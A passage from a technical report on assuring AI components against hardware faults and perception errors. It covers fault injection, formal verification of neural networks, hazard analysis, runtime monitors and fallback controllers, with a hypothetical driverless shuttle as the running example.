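In the last row, 24.5% of runs ended in a forward collision and 61% in a side collision. Most of the increase came from the choice of bits, since the pairs found by the search were already dangerous when injected at random times. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the search, because the random faults changed only sign bits, while the search could also choose exponent bits. A fairer test would have drawn random pairs from all the bits.

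Even so, the two kinds of result are compatible. Suppose one pair in 10,000 is critical, which would mean 5.3 million critical pairs. A tester who tries 299 random pairs has a 3% chance of hitting one. If all 299 are harmless, the zero-failure bound supports the claim that fewer than 1% of pairs are critical. That claim is true, but it doesn't show that critical pairs exist or where they are.

Stray radiation strikes at random, so the average is still the right basis for estimating its risk. But the average can mislead when faults aren't random. An attacker who can flip bits will choose the worst ones, and a defective chip like those at ByteDance can repeat its error on trip after trip. Unlike an average, a search also shows a developer which weights to protect.

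### Injecting wrong perceptions and failed services

Developers can skip the hardware altogether and inject the error it might cause. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, altered the information about other vehicles that a simulated driverless car's perception software passes to its control software. The car had to cross a street with five other vehicles approaching. The researchers ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them:

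| Injected error | Odds of a collision, compared with clean runs |
|---|---|
| A vehicle goes undetected | 5.20 times |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 times |
| Vehicles appear in the wrong direction | 2.52 times |
| A vehicle appears that doesn't exist | 2.23 times |
| Information arrives about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 times |
| Vehicles appear at the wrong distance | 1.46 times, which could be chance |

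Collisions happened in about 1% of clean runs. At such low rates, the odds nearly equal the probability, so an undetected vehicle made collisions about five times as common.

These ratios probably understate the effect of an error when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The error didn't occur in about four out of five of those runs, but they still counted as runs with an injected error. The order of the table also depends on the size chosen for each error, since a delay of three seconds might well be worse than a missing part of the view.

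Nascimento and colleagues kept the control software simple, so the numbers would differ for another vehicle, but the method suits the shuttle well. The shuttle's developer could remove a pedestrian from the detector's output for one second and see whether the shuttle still stops in time. The result would apply to anything that hides the pedestrian from the detector for that same second, such as mud, a flipped bit or a grey coat.

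A similar method works for tools and remote services. The tester replaces the real service with a stand-in that misbehaves on request. For an agent that pays invoices through an accounting service, the tests could include these:

| Injected fault | What the tester looks for |
|---|---|
| The service doesn't answer | The agent stops and leaves a record of the invoices it has paid |
| The answer takes a minute | The agent doesn't order the same payment twice |
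| The service pays, but the confirmation gets lost | The agent checks the account before it tries again |
| The service returns yesterday's balance in the usual format | The agent checks the date before it relies on the figure |

The lost confirmation is easy to overlook because the payment went through. To the agent it looks the same as a failed payment, so the obvious reaction is to try again, which pays the invoice twice.

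Rubey and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which faulty tools led agents either to change their plans and recover or to fail at one step after another. Those results don't apply to damaged weights, because the fault is then in the model that has to recover, not in a tool it uses.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

Most of these studies flip one or two bits in a stored number, but real hardware often fails in other ways. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* simulated defective circuits, which corrupted about 600 million output values. Just over half of these became zero. Among the values with flipped bits, fewer than 40% had only one flipped bit, and the exponent bits flipped least often.

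Random single flips can therefore overstate or understate the harm from real faults. They hit the exponent too often, which overstates the harm per fault. They also damage only one number at a time, which can understate it, because a fault in a GPU's control circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of the affected processor block. The simulations that produced those GPU figures represent lasting defects, as if a wire were stuck at 0 or 1, and a passing particle may leave a different pattern.

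The usual kind of error correction would also normally catch the pairs of flipped bits that researchers choose to get past it. If both flips fall in the same stretch of memory, it detects them, and the hardware would normally report the error instead of letting the system carry on. If they fall in different stretches, it repairs both. The agent and driver-assistance studies therefore apply best to memory without this protection, such as that on Memon and colleagues' board, or to errors that the protection misses, like the one Lei and colleagues found at ByteDance.

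How closely injected faults must match real ones depends on the conclusion a developer wants to draw. To show that a weakness exists, the developer need only inject a fault that could really happen. If a flipped bit makes the shuttle ignore a pedestrian, the developer has something to fix, however rare the flip. To estimate a failure rate, the developer must also inject faults in the same proportions as they really occur. Suppose zeroed values are dangerous in 0.1% of cases and flipped bits in 2%. If real faults are half of each kind, the true rate is about 1%, but a campaign that only flips bits would give an estimate of 2%.

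*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* suggests drawing injected errors from measured distributions, so that zeros, multiple bit flips and damaged groups of values occur as often as they do in the measurements. This is a clear improvement, but a developer needs measurements for the specific chip, and few chipmakers publish them.

Developers can also check whether different methods produce the same failure. In some of Kučerák and colleagues' trials, the network gave the same answer to every photograph after the pulse. Memon and colleagues saw the same failure in the proton beam, on different hardware and with a different cause, when their classifier labelled 39 pictures in a row "bird". For the shuttle, the equivalent would be a detector that gives every image the same low score, on time and without an error message. The shuttle's developer can inject that output directly and see whether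 anything stops it.

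## Evidence from mathematical proof and hazard analysis

A fault injection campaign tests some of the faults in a fault model, and the developer has to infer the effects of the rest. For some networks, a mathematical proof can cover every fault in the model. The developer still has to choose those faults, and engineers do this with hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could hurt someone.

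### What a proof about a network states

A proof about a neural network usually shows that every input in one set produces an output in another set. The input set might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most 1% in each pixel, and the output set might contain every score of 0.05 or more. No tester could run that many images, so the proof uses calculations on ranges of values instead.

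Take a toy version of the shuttle's detector. Each camera supplies one number between 0 and 1, L for left and R for right, which rises with the evidence for a pedestrian. The network has two hidden units and an output:

A = max(0, L + R)

B = max(0, L − R)

Output = A − B

The shuttle brakes if the network's output is at least 0.5. Suppose a fault means the left camera could deliver any value, while the right camera detects a person and delivers at least 0.6. We can check whether the shuttle always brakes by carrying the lowest and highest possible values, called interval bounds, through the network.

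| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| L | 0 | 1 |
| R | 0.6 | 1 |
| A | 0.6 | 2 |
| L − R | −1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output, A − B | 0.2 | 2 |

The lower bound of 0.2 is below 0.5, so this calculation does not prove that the shuttle always brakes. It does always brake, because the output never falls below 0.6. The bound is too low because it combines A = 0.6, which requires L to be 0, with B = 0.4, which requires L to be 1, and L cannot be both at once.

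Splitting the range of L at 0.5 solves the problem. If L is at most 0.5, B is 0 and the output is at least 0.6. If L is 0.5 or more, A is at least 1.1 and B is at most 0.4, so the output is at least 0.7. Together, the two cases prove that the shuttle brakes.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. Suppose each layer outputs the sum and the difference of the two values it receives, plus a constant that keeps both positive. Apart from the constants, two such layers double the original values, so the true ranges double in width every two layers, while the interval bounds double at every layer. The bounds are twice as wide as the true ranges after two layers, 32 times as wide after ten and about 1,000 times as wide after twenty.

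Interval bounds are an incomplete method. Any proof they give is valid, but they can fail to prove a property that is true. Better incomplete methods carry formulas through the network instead of pairs of numbers, which preserves more of the links between units. Given enough time, a complete method always finds either a proof or a counterexample, which is a specific input that breaks the property. Many complete methods work like the example above, calculating bounds and splitting the problem wherever the bounds are inconclusive. They can be slow because 300 units like A and B have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, although good bounds rule out most of these.

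### From collision avoidance to the 2026 competition

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. According to Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, its designers considered neural networks because systems in this family look up their advice in precalculated tables, which are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware. Networks take less memory but don't reproduce the tables perfectly, so researchers have also proposed a hybrid design, Safety Net, that keeps the stored advice correct.

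The task is unusually well suited to proof. Each network has only 300 units and five inputs. The inputs describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so engineers can define a dangerous situation as a few ranges of numbers. One property is that the network must never advise that the way is clear when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that early attempts to check ten such properties on 45 networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 combinations of network and property, with a limit of about two minutes per combination. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

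The competition's main track had 3,373 problems on 467 networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the problems, finding 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 92%.

The participants propose the problems and vote on which ones belong in the main track, so the 94% is not the share of useful properties that a developer could prove. Many of the input sets are also tiny. In one group of problems, a camera indoors moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a fraction of a thousandth of a degree, and the network must still recognise the same object. α,β-CROWN proved the property in 93 of these 100 problems, but a shuttle's cameras shake far more than the camera in these problems.

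The problems closest to the shuttle's involve a simplified object detector that must keep at least one correct detection above its confidence threshold when the image changes slightly. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of these 72 problems, which used images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tools did much worse on three networks that read traffic signs. Two of these networks correctly recognise over 95% of German signs, but no tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign problems, and the best tool found counterexamples to 36.

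### Writing a fault as a set

Sensor noise can be described directly as a set of possible inputs. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part from a series of sensor readings. In some of its problems, between 2 and 16 readings may be wrong by 5% to 40%, and the estimate must stay close to its original value. Seven tools settled all 62 problems on these networks, proving 45 and refuting 17.

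A proof can represent a missing or broken sensor by letting its reading take any value, like L in the toy detector. Such a proof covers black, frozen and scrambled pictures. For a real camera, however, the possible pictures include patterns that would fool almost any detector, so the property is probably false. The fully blocked lens is easier to handle because every pixel of the left image lies in a narrow range of browns. But the right image still has to show a pedestrian, and no formula describes all images of pedestrians. A developer can prove the property for small changes to one photograph of one person, but needs a new proof for the next person.

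A flipped bit in a weight changes the network instead of its input, so the proof has to cover a set of networks. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes BFAVerifier, a tool that does this for networks whose weights are stored as small whole numbers, typically of 4 or 8 bits.

In the worked example, one 4-bit weight is stored as −1. Flipping one of its bits changes it to −2, −3, −5 or 7. For one input, the fault-free network's two outputs are 0 and −0.14, so it assigns the first label. If the weight becomes 7, the second output rises to 1 and the network assigns the second label.

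Checking each faulty network separately would take too long. A network with 130,000 parameters of 8 bits each has about a million versions with one flipped bit. BFAVerifier therefore works in two steps:

1. It takes one parameter at a time, replaces it with ranges that include every value the flips could produce, and carries bounds through the network. If the bounds are inconclusive, it splits the ranges.
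2. It passes any parameters that are still in doubt to an exact solver, which looks for a flip and an input that together break the property.

BFAVerifier was run on a network of that size that recognises handwritten digits. It settled 306 of 360 problems within an hour each, with 296 proofs and 10 counterexamples. On this network and a slightly smaller one, the first step averaged about 12 minutes for a fixed image and 34 minutes when the pixels could vary slightly.

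A network's tolerance to bit flips was hard to predict from its design. With 8-bit weights, a network with five layers of 30 units kept its answer on all 20 test images, whichever single bit flipped. For a network with five layers of 50 units, the tool found a flip that changed the answer for every image.

The results for collision avoidance were worse. Zhang and colleagues tested 55 pairs, each made up of a network and a property that held without faults, and allowed up to one, two or four flipped bits in any one parameter. Of the resulting 165 problems, BFAVerifier proved 14, refuted 133 and ran out of time on 18. On average, at least 98% of the parameters passed the first step for every property, but a single vulnerable parameter is enough to break a property. A developer can still use the failed proofs to protect only the few parameters that didn't pass.

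BFAVerifier assumes that only one parameter is damaged. Covering any two would mean checking over 8 billion pairs in the network with 130,000 parameters. Real hardware faults often damage many values together, so its proofs don't cover some of the most important cases. Another method, ModelStar, lets many weights vary within ranges at the same time. *NNV3* (2026) describes verification software that includes ModelStar, and reports that ModelStar's result is exact for a single input if the varying weights are all in one layer. With several layers, ModelStar gives valid bounds that may be loose.

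Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows why faulty weights are harder to handle than faulty inputs. When the weights are fixed, each unit multiplies unknown values by known numbers and adds the results, but when the weights are also unknown, it multiplies unknowns by each other. Even for networks without on-off units, where the usual questions about inputs are easy, letting the weights vary within tiny ranges makes the problem as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to single bit flips because they leave each weight only a few possible values.

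### What a proof leaves open

A proved property may not be the one that matters for safety. Many proofs about image networks show that small changes to the image don't change the output, but a person detector that never detects anyone would also have this property. Similarly, the proof that a collision avoidance network never labels a dangerous situation clear doesn't show that its advice to turn left is good.

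The fault may also lie outside the set that the proof covers. A proof about wrong pixel values doesn't cover an image that arrives 0.3 seconds late, because the mathematical function doesn't represent time.

The network analysed in a proof can also differ from the one running on the shuttle. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification tools treat networks as if they used exact real numbers, whereas computers round. In the toy detector, the output is at least 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5, so ordinary rounding can't change the result. A property that holds by only a millionth might fail on the shuttle's processor. It makes sense for developers to prove a slightly stricter property than they need, and to check that the shuttle has loaded the weights they analysed.

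The proof tools also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems on vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 123. ACT's result could reflect a real advance or a bug. The competition couldn't determine which, because the people who set these problems had removed most of those with known counterexamples. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

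ISO/IEC's draft specification on verification and validation treats formal methods, which include these proofs, as a complement to testing. The two work well together in practice because every counterexample can be used as a test case. For the shuttle, proof is most promising for the simple code around the detector, such as the limiter that caps the shuttle's speed at 10 km/h. Evidence for the 3% miss rate will have to come from tests.

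### Three analyses of a blocked camera

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts. Engineers list the ways each part can fail and follow each failure to its effect on the whole system. They often rate its severity, its frequency and the difficulty of detecting it from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings. With invented ratings, the rows for the shuttle's left camera could look like this:

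| Failure | Effect on the shuttle | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mud hides the whole view | Misses more people until it slows down | 9 | 6 | 3 | 162 |
| The picture freezes | May miss anyone who has appeared since, at full speed | 9 | 2 | 9 | 162 |
| Pictures arrive 0.3 seconds late | Starts braking up to 1.7 metres too late | 7 | 3 | 6 | 126 |
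| No picture arrives | Slows down, because the software notices the gap | 4 | 4 | 1 | 16 |

This gives the developer a roughly ordered list of faults to test. The frozen picture, for which the shuttle still has no accuracy level, has the same product as the mud, which the developer has already planned for. The equal products shouldn't be taken too seriously, since the ratings are judgements and the two failures need different remedies (more frequent cleaning for mud, a better monitor for a frozen picture). FMEA's main weakness is that each row normally describes one failure with everything else working.

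Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted event back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose the event is that the shuttle continues at 20 km/h with a blocked lens. This requires a blockage, and also either a monitor that misses it or a speed controller that ignores the monitor's report. If a blockage happens 10⁻⁴ times an hour, the monitor misses 1 in 100 and the controller ignores 1 report in 1,000, the event occurs about

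10⁻⁴ × (1/100 + 1/1,000) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ times an hour

The monitor accounts for ten elevenths of this, so the developer would gain little by perfecting the controller.

The multiplication is valid only if the causes are independent. Suppose mud covers each lens 1% of the time. If the lenses got dirty independently, both would be covered 0.01% of the time. But if the same puddles splash both, so that the right lens is also covered for a tenth of the time the left one is, both are covered 0.1% of the time, which is ten times as often. A careful analyst gives the puddle its own branch in the tree, as a single cause that can blind the shuttle. The shuttle's fault model currently leaves out the case where both lenses are covered at once, and the shared cause is a good reason to test it.

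System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) doesn't need a broken part to start from. Engineers map who or what controls the system, which commands they give and what information they rely on. Then they ask how each command could be dangerous. For the command to slow to 10 km/h, the answers might include these:

| Problem with the command | How it could endanger someone |
|---|---|
| Nothing gives it | A thin smear hides a pedestrian but leaves the picture clear enough to satisfy the monitor |
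| It comes in the wrong place | The shuttle slows down on a railway crossing and takes twice as long to clear it |
| It comes too late | Someone steps into the road while the shuttle is still at full speed |
| It ends too soon | Rain washes off some of the mud, the monitor passes the lens as clean, and the shuttle speeds up with a smear still on it |

In the rain example, the monitor and the speed controller both meet their requirements, but the requirement for when the shuttle may speed up again is wrong. An FMEA of the camera could easily miss this, because it covers what happens when the camera gets worse, and here the camera is getting better. STPA also covers people's actions, such as a cleaner wiping the lens with a greasy cloth and confirming that it is clean. But it doesn't supply probabilities, so it can't show which of these dangers is the most likely.

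The list of dangers from these analyses can have gaps, as any list of faults can, and it doesn't show what the shuttle will do. The developer still needs a test or a proof for each danger on the list. Some of these tests are easy to run. For the rain example, a tester can cover a lens, wipe half of it clean and see whether the shuttle speeds up.

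## Evidence that faults are detected and the fallback works

The monitor accounted for ten elevenths of the risk in the fault tree for the shuttle's blocked lens. The developer therefore also needs evidence about the parts that detect faults and take over, however well the pedestrian detector does in tests.

### A simple part that can take over

Many designs follow the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three components. A high-performance controller does the normal work, with no guarantee of safety. A safe controller typically just halts the machine or performs a few basic operations. A safety monitor selects which of the two controls the system. Engineers first used the architecture to try out complex new controllers on safety-critical systems, and a trained model poses much the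 same problem.

The safe controller doesn't have to do everything the AI does. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental. The shuttle's safe controller could be a few hundred lines of code that slow the shuttle to a stop without a map of the loop, and engineers can verify such code by conventional means.

The monitor has to hand over control while the safe controller can still stop the shuttle in time. At 20 km/h the shuttle travels 2.8 metres during a half-second reaction time and another 3.9 metres while braking at 4 m/s². Even perfect brake code therefore cannot stop it before it reaches an obstacle that appears less than about 6.6 metres ahead.

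In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) build a guarantee on this kind of calculation. They pair a car's trained perception with a conventional obstacle detector that uses LiDAR. The detector is certain to find an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle is at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software settings. Suppose the shuttle had such a detector, with k = 0.05 and b = 0.2 metres. At 6.6 metres, the guarantee would cover anything at least 0.53 metres tall, including a standing child. It would cover a person lying in the road, 0.3 metres high, only within 2 metres, and the shuttle can stop in that distance only from about 9 km/h or less.

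The guarantee also requires that the checking software never approve an unsafe action. The vehicle must start in a state from which a safe action exists, and each safe action must lead to another such state. The sensor and software must stay within their stated limits, so mud on the LiDAR could invalidate the guarantee.

In an earlier version of this design, the safety layer could only order a full stop, which made the car overcautious even when the AI had no fault. In Bansal and colleagues' version, the safety layer first tells the AI which limits it violated, and the AI proposes a new action. The safety layer overrides the AI only if that action is also unsafe. The shuttle would have to fit this second attempt into its half-second.

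*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents that propose changes to cloud systems. Its gate enforces an approval procedure for every change, but the judgement that a change is harmless is still probabilistic. A simple rule, such as a cap on each payment, is easier to check but covers less.

### What monitors look for

No single monitor catches every kind of fault, so developers usually combine several:

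| Monitor | What it checks | A fault it can catch | A fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input plausibility check | Brightness, sharpness and similar properties | Mud over a whole lens | A thin smear |
| Detector of unfamiliar inputs | How far an input is from the training data | A kind of vehicle absent from training | A familiar scene that the model gets wrong |
| Checksum, a short number calculated from stored data | Whether the data have changed | A flipped bit in a weight | A processor that multiplies wrongly |
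| Duplicated computation | Whether two runs agree | A passing error in one run | A defect that gives the same wrong result twice |
| Comparison between sensors | Whether the cameras agree | One blocked lens | Mud on both lenses |
| Time-out | Whether data arrive on time | A dead camera | A frozen picture that keeps arriving on time |

A frozen camera image needs its own check. Sensor noise makes successive images from a working camera differ slightly even when nothing in view moves, so a monitor can treat two identical images as a fault. This check would take very little code and would let the developer start filling in the accuracy table row that still has no level.

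Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) present templates for safety arguments that divide monitoring among three guards, one each for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. They also ask the developer to justify that the guards are sufficient together. Two guards can each pass their own tests and still miss a problem that neither covers.

### How well recent monitors do

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested a behaviour monitor on a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Its one rule is that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres ahead, the detector must give them a score above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. In 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, the detector broke the safety requirement in 31 without reporting a fault. The monitor caught 29 of these. It raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs and used less than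 0.1% of the detector's processor time.

Because the samples are small, 29 detections out of 31 could reflect a true detection rate anywhere from about 79% to 99%. Yang and Wang calculate that the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% of runs, which would be about two false alarms an hour if each run lasted a minute.

In the two failures that the monitor missed, the detector had labelled the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a rule that a real pedestrian must never get the label "statue". But a monitor on the road has no independent way to identify real pedestrians, so it could enforce this rule only with another source of information, such as a second sensor.

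For flipped bits in language models, Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *LM-Fix*, use the model as its own test instrument. While the model is known to be sound, they run it on a fixed test prompt and store the numbers that its last layer produces. In operation, the model writes its answer to the user and then runs the test prompt again before the answer goes out. If the new numbers differ from the stored ones, something has changed. They injected 500,000 single flips into each of ten models:

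| Length of the test prompt | Single flips caught | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1% to 47.6% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 40 tokens | 81.0% to 99.6% | 0.6% to 1.5% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

Tahmasivand and colleagues recommend a length of 200 tokens for the check. Their abstract gives a detection rate of more than 94%, but at that length the rate was below 94% for five of the ten models. Most of the bit flips it missed were in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the model predicted text. The check caught all the deliberate attacks they tried.

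They give no false alarm rate, which is a serious gap because this method flags any difference, and the last digits of a model's calculations can change with the number of requests a server handles at once. On a busy server, the check could report damage in a healthy model unless the operator runs the test prompt under fixed conditions. It can also miss a temporary error that corrupts the user's answer but is gone before the test prompt runs.

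Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025) object in *BitFlipScope* that one fixed prompt may leave some weights unused, and that an attacker who knows the prompt could exploit this. Varying the prompts would help with both problems but would require storing more reference results.

Checksums are more exact but cover less. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* adds them to the stored intermediate results that many requests share. They caught all 120 injected flips without a false alarm. The trials mainly confirmed that the code works, since the method guarantees detection of any single flip present when the check begins. The check misses a bit that flips after it but before the server uses the data, though the next check limits the damage to one batch of requests.

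*TrainSDC* (2026) reports on a monitor for training that repeats part of the model's calculations and checks whether certain values have grown too much. On a small Llama model, it caught 43% of corruptions that affected 10 numbers and 86% of those that affected 100,000. The repeated calculation caught every direct corruption in the part it covers, so the misses came from elsewhere. Across both models tested, the monitor raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. A false alarm does little harm in training, where it means repeating a step, but a shuttle that checked ten images a second would have one about every three minutes at the same rate.

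Repeating a calculation on the same chip isn't enough if the chip has a lasting defect. Some of the defective GPUs at ByteDance got the same computation wrong every time, so the second run has to use different hardware.

Evidence is often more limited for monitors that compare AI models or flag unfamiliar scenes. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes one monitor of each kind for automated vehicles. Both worked in a first evaluation, but that evaluation was qualitative and tested each monitor separately, so it gives no rates that a safety argument could use.

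### Coverage, delay and false alarms

A developer has to measure a monitor's detection coverage, delay and false alarm rate, because any one of them is easy to improve if the others are allowed to get worse. A monitor that always raises an alarm has perfect coverage, but it also raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. One that waits for ten bad images in a row has few false alarms, but it detects the fault too late.

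*ReAP* (2026), a study of failure monitors for robots, measures missed failures, false alarms and delay. Its delay score averages the time of the first alarm over all failed runs, as a fraction of each run's length, and counts a missed failure as 1. If misses were left out, a monitor that caught only the easy failures would look faster. The study also reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs that raised no alarm. Balanced accuracy helps in ranking monitors, but like the F1 score it can hide whether a monitor misses failures or raises false alarms, so it is too coarse for a safety claim.

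The shuttle must start braking within half a second of the mud landing. At ten images a second, three bad images in a row take up to 0.3 seconds. If processing takes 0.05 seconds and the brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond, the total is up to 0.45 seconds. Waiting for a fourth image could raise it to 0.55 seconds, which is over the limit.

Coverage determines how many faults get through. If faults occur λ times an hour and the monitor catches a share c of them in time, then

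Undetected faults per hour = λ · (1 − c)

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each shuttle drives ten hours a day and has a blocked lens once in 10,000 driving hours. The fleet has 365 blockages a year, and monitors with 99% coverage miss about four of them. A shuttle with a missed blockage continues at full speed until staff clean the lens that evening, on average five hours later, so the missed blockages add up to about 18 hours a year of driving at full speed with a blocked lens. The 361 blockages that the monitors detect add up to about 10 minutes, because each shuttle has slowed down within 1.7 seconds.

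On these figures, raising coverage from 99% to 99.5% cuts exposure by about nine hours a year, while halving the reaction time cuts it by 90 seconds. Delay still matters to anyone who steps into the road as the mud hits a lens, and it matters far more if both lenses fail at once.

The 99% coverage figure applies only to the faults in the fault model. That model leaves out half-covered lenses, so if the monitor often misses them, its real coverage is lower.

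False alarms also create a risk. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm every 100 hours. Since real blockages occur once in 10,000 hours, about 99 out of 100 alarms are false. If one in 10,000 of the resulting sudden slowdowns injures a standing passenger, false alarms cause one injury every million hours.

Without the monitor, there would be a 5% chance that someone depends on the brakes in the five hours before a blocked lens is cleaned. If the shuttle, travelling at full speed with one camera, misses a tenth of these people, blocked lenses would lead to one missed pedestrian every two million hours. The monitor would then cause more accidents than it prevents, although a fall is usually less serious than being hit. Reducing false alarms to one in 1,000 hours would reverse this. False alarms are also a problem because staff who have wiped 99 clean lenses may not look closely at the next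 one.

### Whether the takeover works

An alarm helps only if the response to it prevents the harm. *Dual Stress* (2026) tests this in a physics simulator by rerunning 85 scenarios in which a new warning signal had preceded a collision, this time with full braking from the moment of the alarm. The collision did not occur in 82 of the reruns (96.5%).

The study notes that nobody has yet run the same scenarios with braking at moments when there was no alarm. If braking at a random moment also prevented most of the collisions, the braking itself would explain the result, rather than the monitor's alarms. The study also delayed, distorted and dropped the monitor's own measurements without retuning its thresholds. Other developers should do the same, because a fault that affects the AI component may affect its monitor too.

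The fallback can also break while nobody is using it. Suppose the shuttle's emergency brake code or its hardware fails silently once in 100,000 hours. If staff test it every T hours, it will be out of order for about T/200,000 of the time on average. That is 1.8% with a yearly test, after 3,650 hours of driving, and 0.005% with a test every morning. A shuttle that must pass an emergency stop test each morning before leaving the depot therefore provides much better evidence that its fallback works than one that passed the same test only at the factory.

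### When two channels fail together

Developers often add a second channel, such as another sensor or another model, and multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. The estimate is valid only if the failures are independent, and channels can fail together even when they share no parts.

Suppose two pedestrian detectors each miss 0.5% of people in good light and 10% in low sun, and the sun is low 5% of the time. In low sun, both miss one person in 100, even if their misses are otherwise independent. Over all conditions, both miss about one person in 1,900. Multiplying their overall miss rates, which are about 1% each, gives only about one in 10,000, so it understates how often both miss the same person by a factor of more than five.

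Shared power has a similar effect. If each camera fails once in 10,000 hours, the chance that both fail independently during the same ten-hour day is one in a million. If one power supply feeds both and fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing both that day is one in 10,000. Better cameras would not reduce the risk from the shared supply. The developer could add a second supply or use brakes that engage when the power fails.

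Shared training data are harder to notice. Two models that learned from the same recordings may both miss the same person, and a monitor that compares their outputs would detect no disagreement. Bansal and colleagues note that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to the correlated faults common in learned components, so they pair the AI with a different algorithm instead of a second network.

### ISO/IEC TR 5469 and its successor

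ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that guard an AI system. It is a technical report, so it provides information, not requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

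TR 5469 sorts AI by how a system uses it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions, for example in diagnosis |
| B1 and B2 | A tool used only while developing the safety-related system |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly |
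| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough to have no effect on it |

It also sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently for Class III. At Level D, developers can apply the existing standards whatever the AI's class, and the AI may keep learning in use.

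If the shuttle relies on its pedestrian detector to brake, the detector is at Level A1. If a separate LiDAR system can stop the shuttle by itself, the developer could argue for Level C or D. TR 5469's example of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A detector that keeps missing people, so the LiDAR has to brake, fits that description well.

TR 5469 describes three architectures: a conventional backup that takes over, a supervisor that keeps the AI's outputs within limits, and redundant AI components whose outputs the system combines. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) presents redundancy as the option for cases where no backup or safe limits exist. TR 5469 also warns that limits can be so tight that the AI merely imitates the supervisor, which removes the reason for using AI.

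For redundant components, TR 5469 recommends using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. It also suggests using simulation to show that redundant networks have no common failures. That is too optimistic for very rare failures, which Butler and Finelli showed a long test can easily miss.

The successor, TS 22440, is to have three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, entered the work programme on 6 May 2024. It is to contain requirements for conventional safety functions that guard AI, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, and Part 2 is to give guidance on the same subject, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*. Comments on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC. This early draft can still change, so developers shouldn't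 yet base a safety argument on its wording.

### How much evidence a guarded AI still needs

If a verified safety layer prevents every dangerous action, the AI behind it seems to need little evidence of its own. Bansal and colleagues' guarantee supports this view, because it does not depend on how the AI works. Concentrating on the safety layer is also practical, because a small brake controller is easier to verify than a large network.

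But real safety layers sometimes fail, and each demand on them is another chance to fail. Suppose the shuttle's fallback fails once in 1,000 demands, and the developer wants at most 10⁻⁷ dangerous events an hour. The AI may then trigger the fallback at most once in 10,000 hours. Showing this at 95% statistical confidence takes about 30,000 hours of testing without a demand. The developer therefore still needs evidence about the AI, although collecting it takes a thousandth of the testing that an unguarded AI would need.

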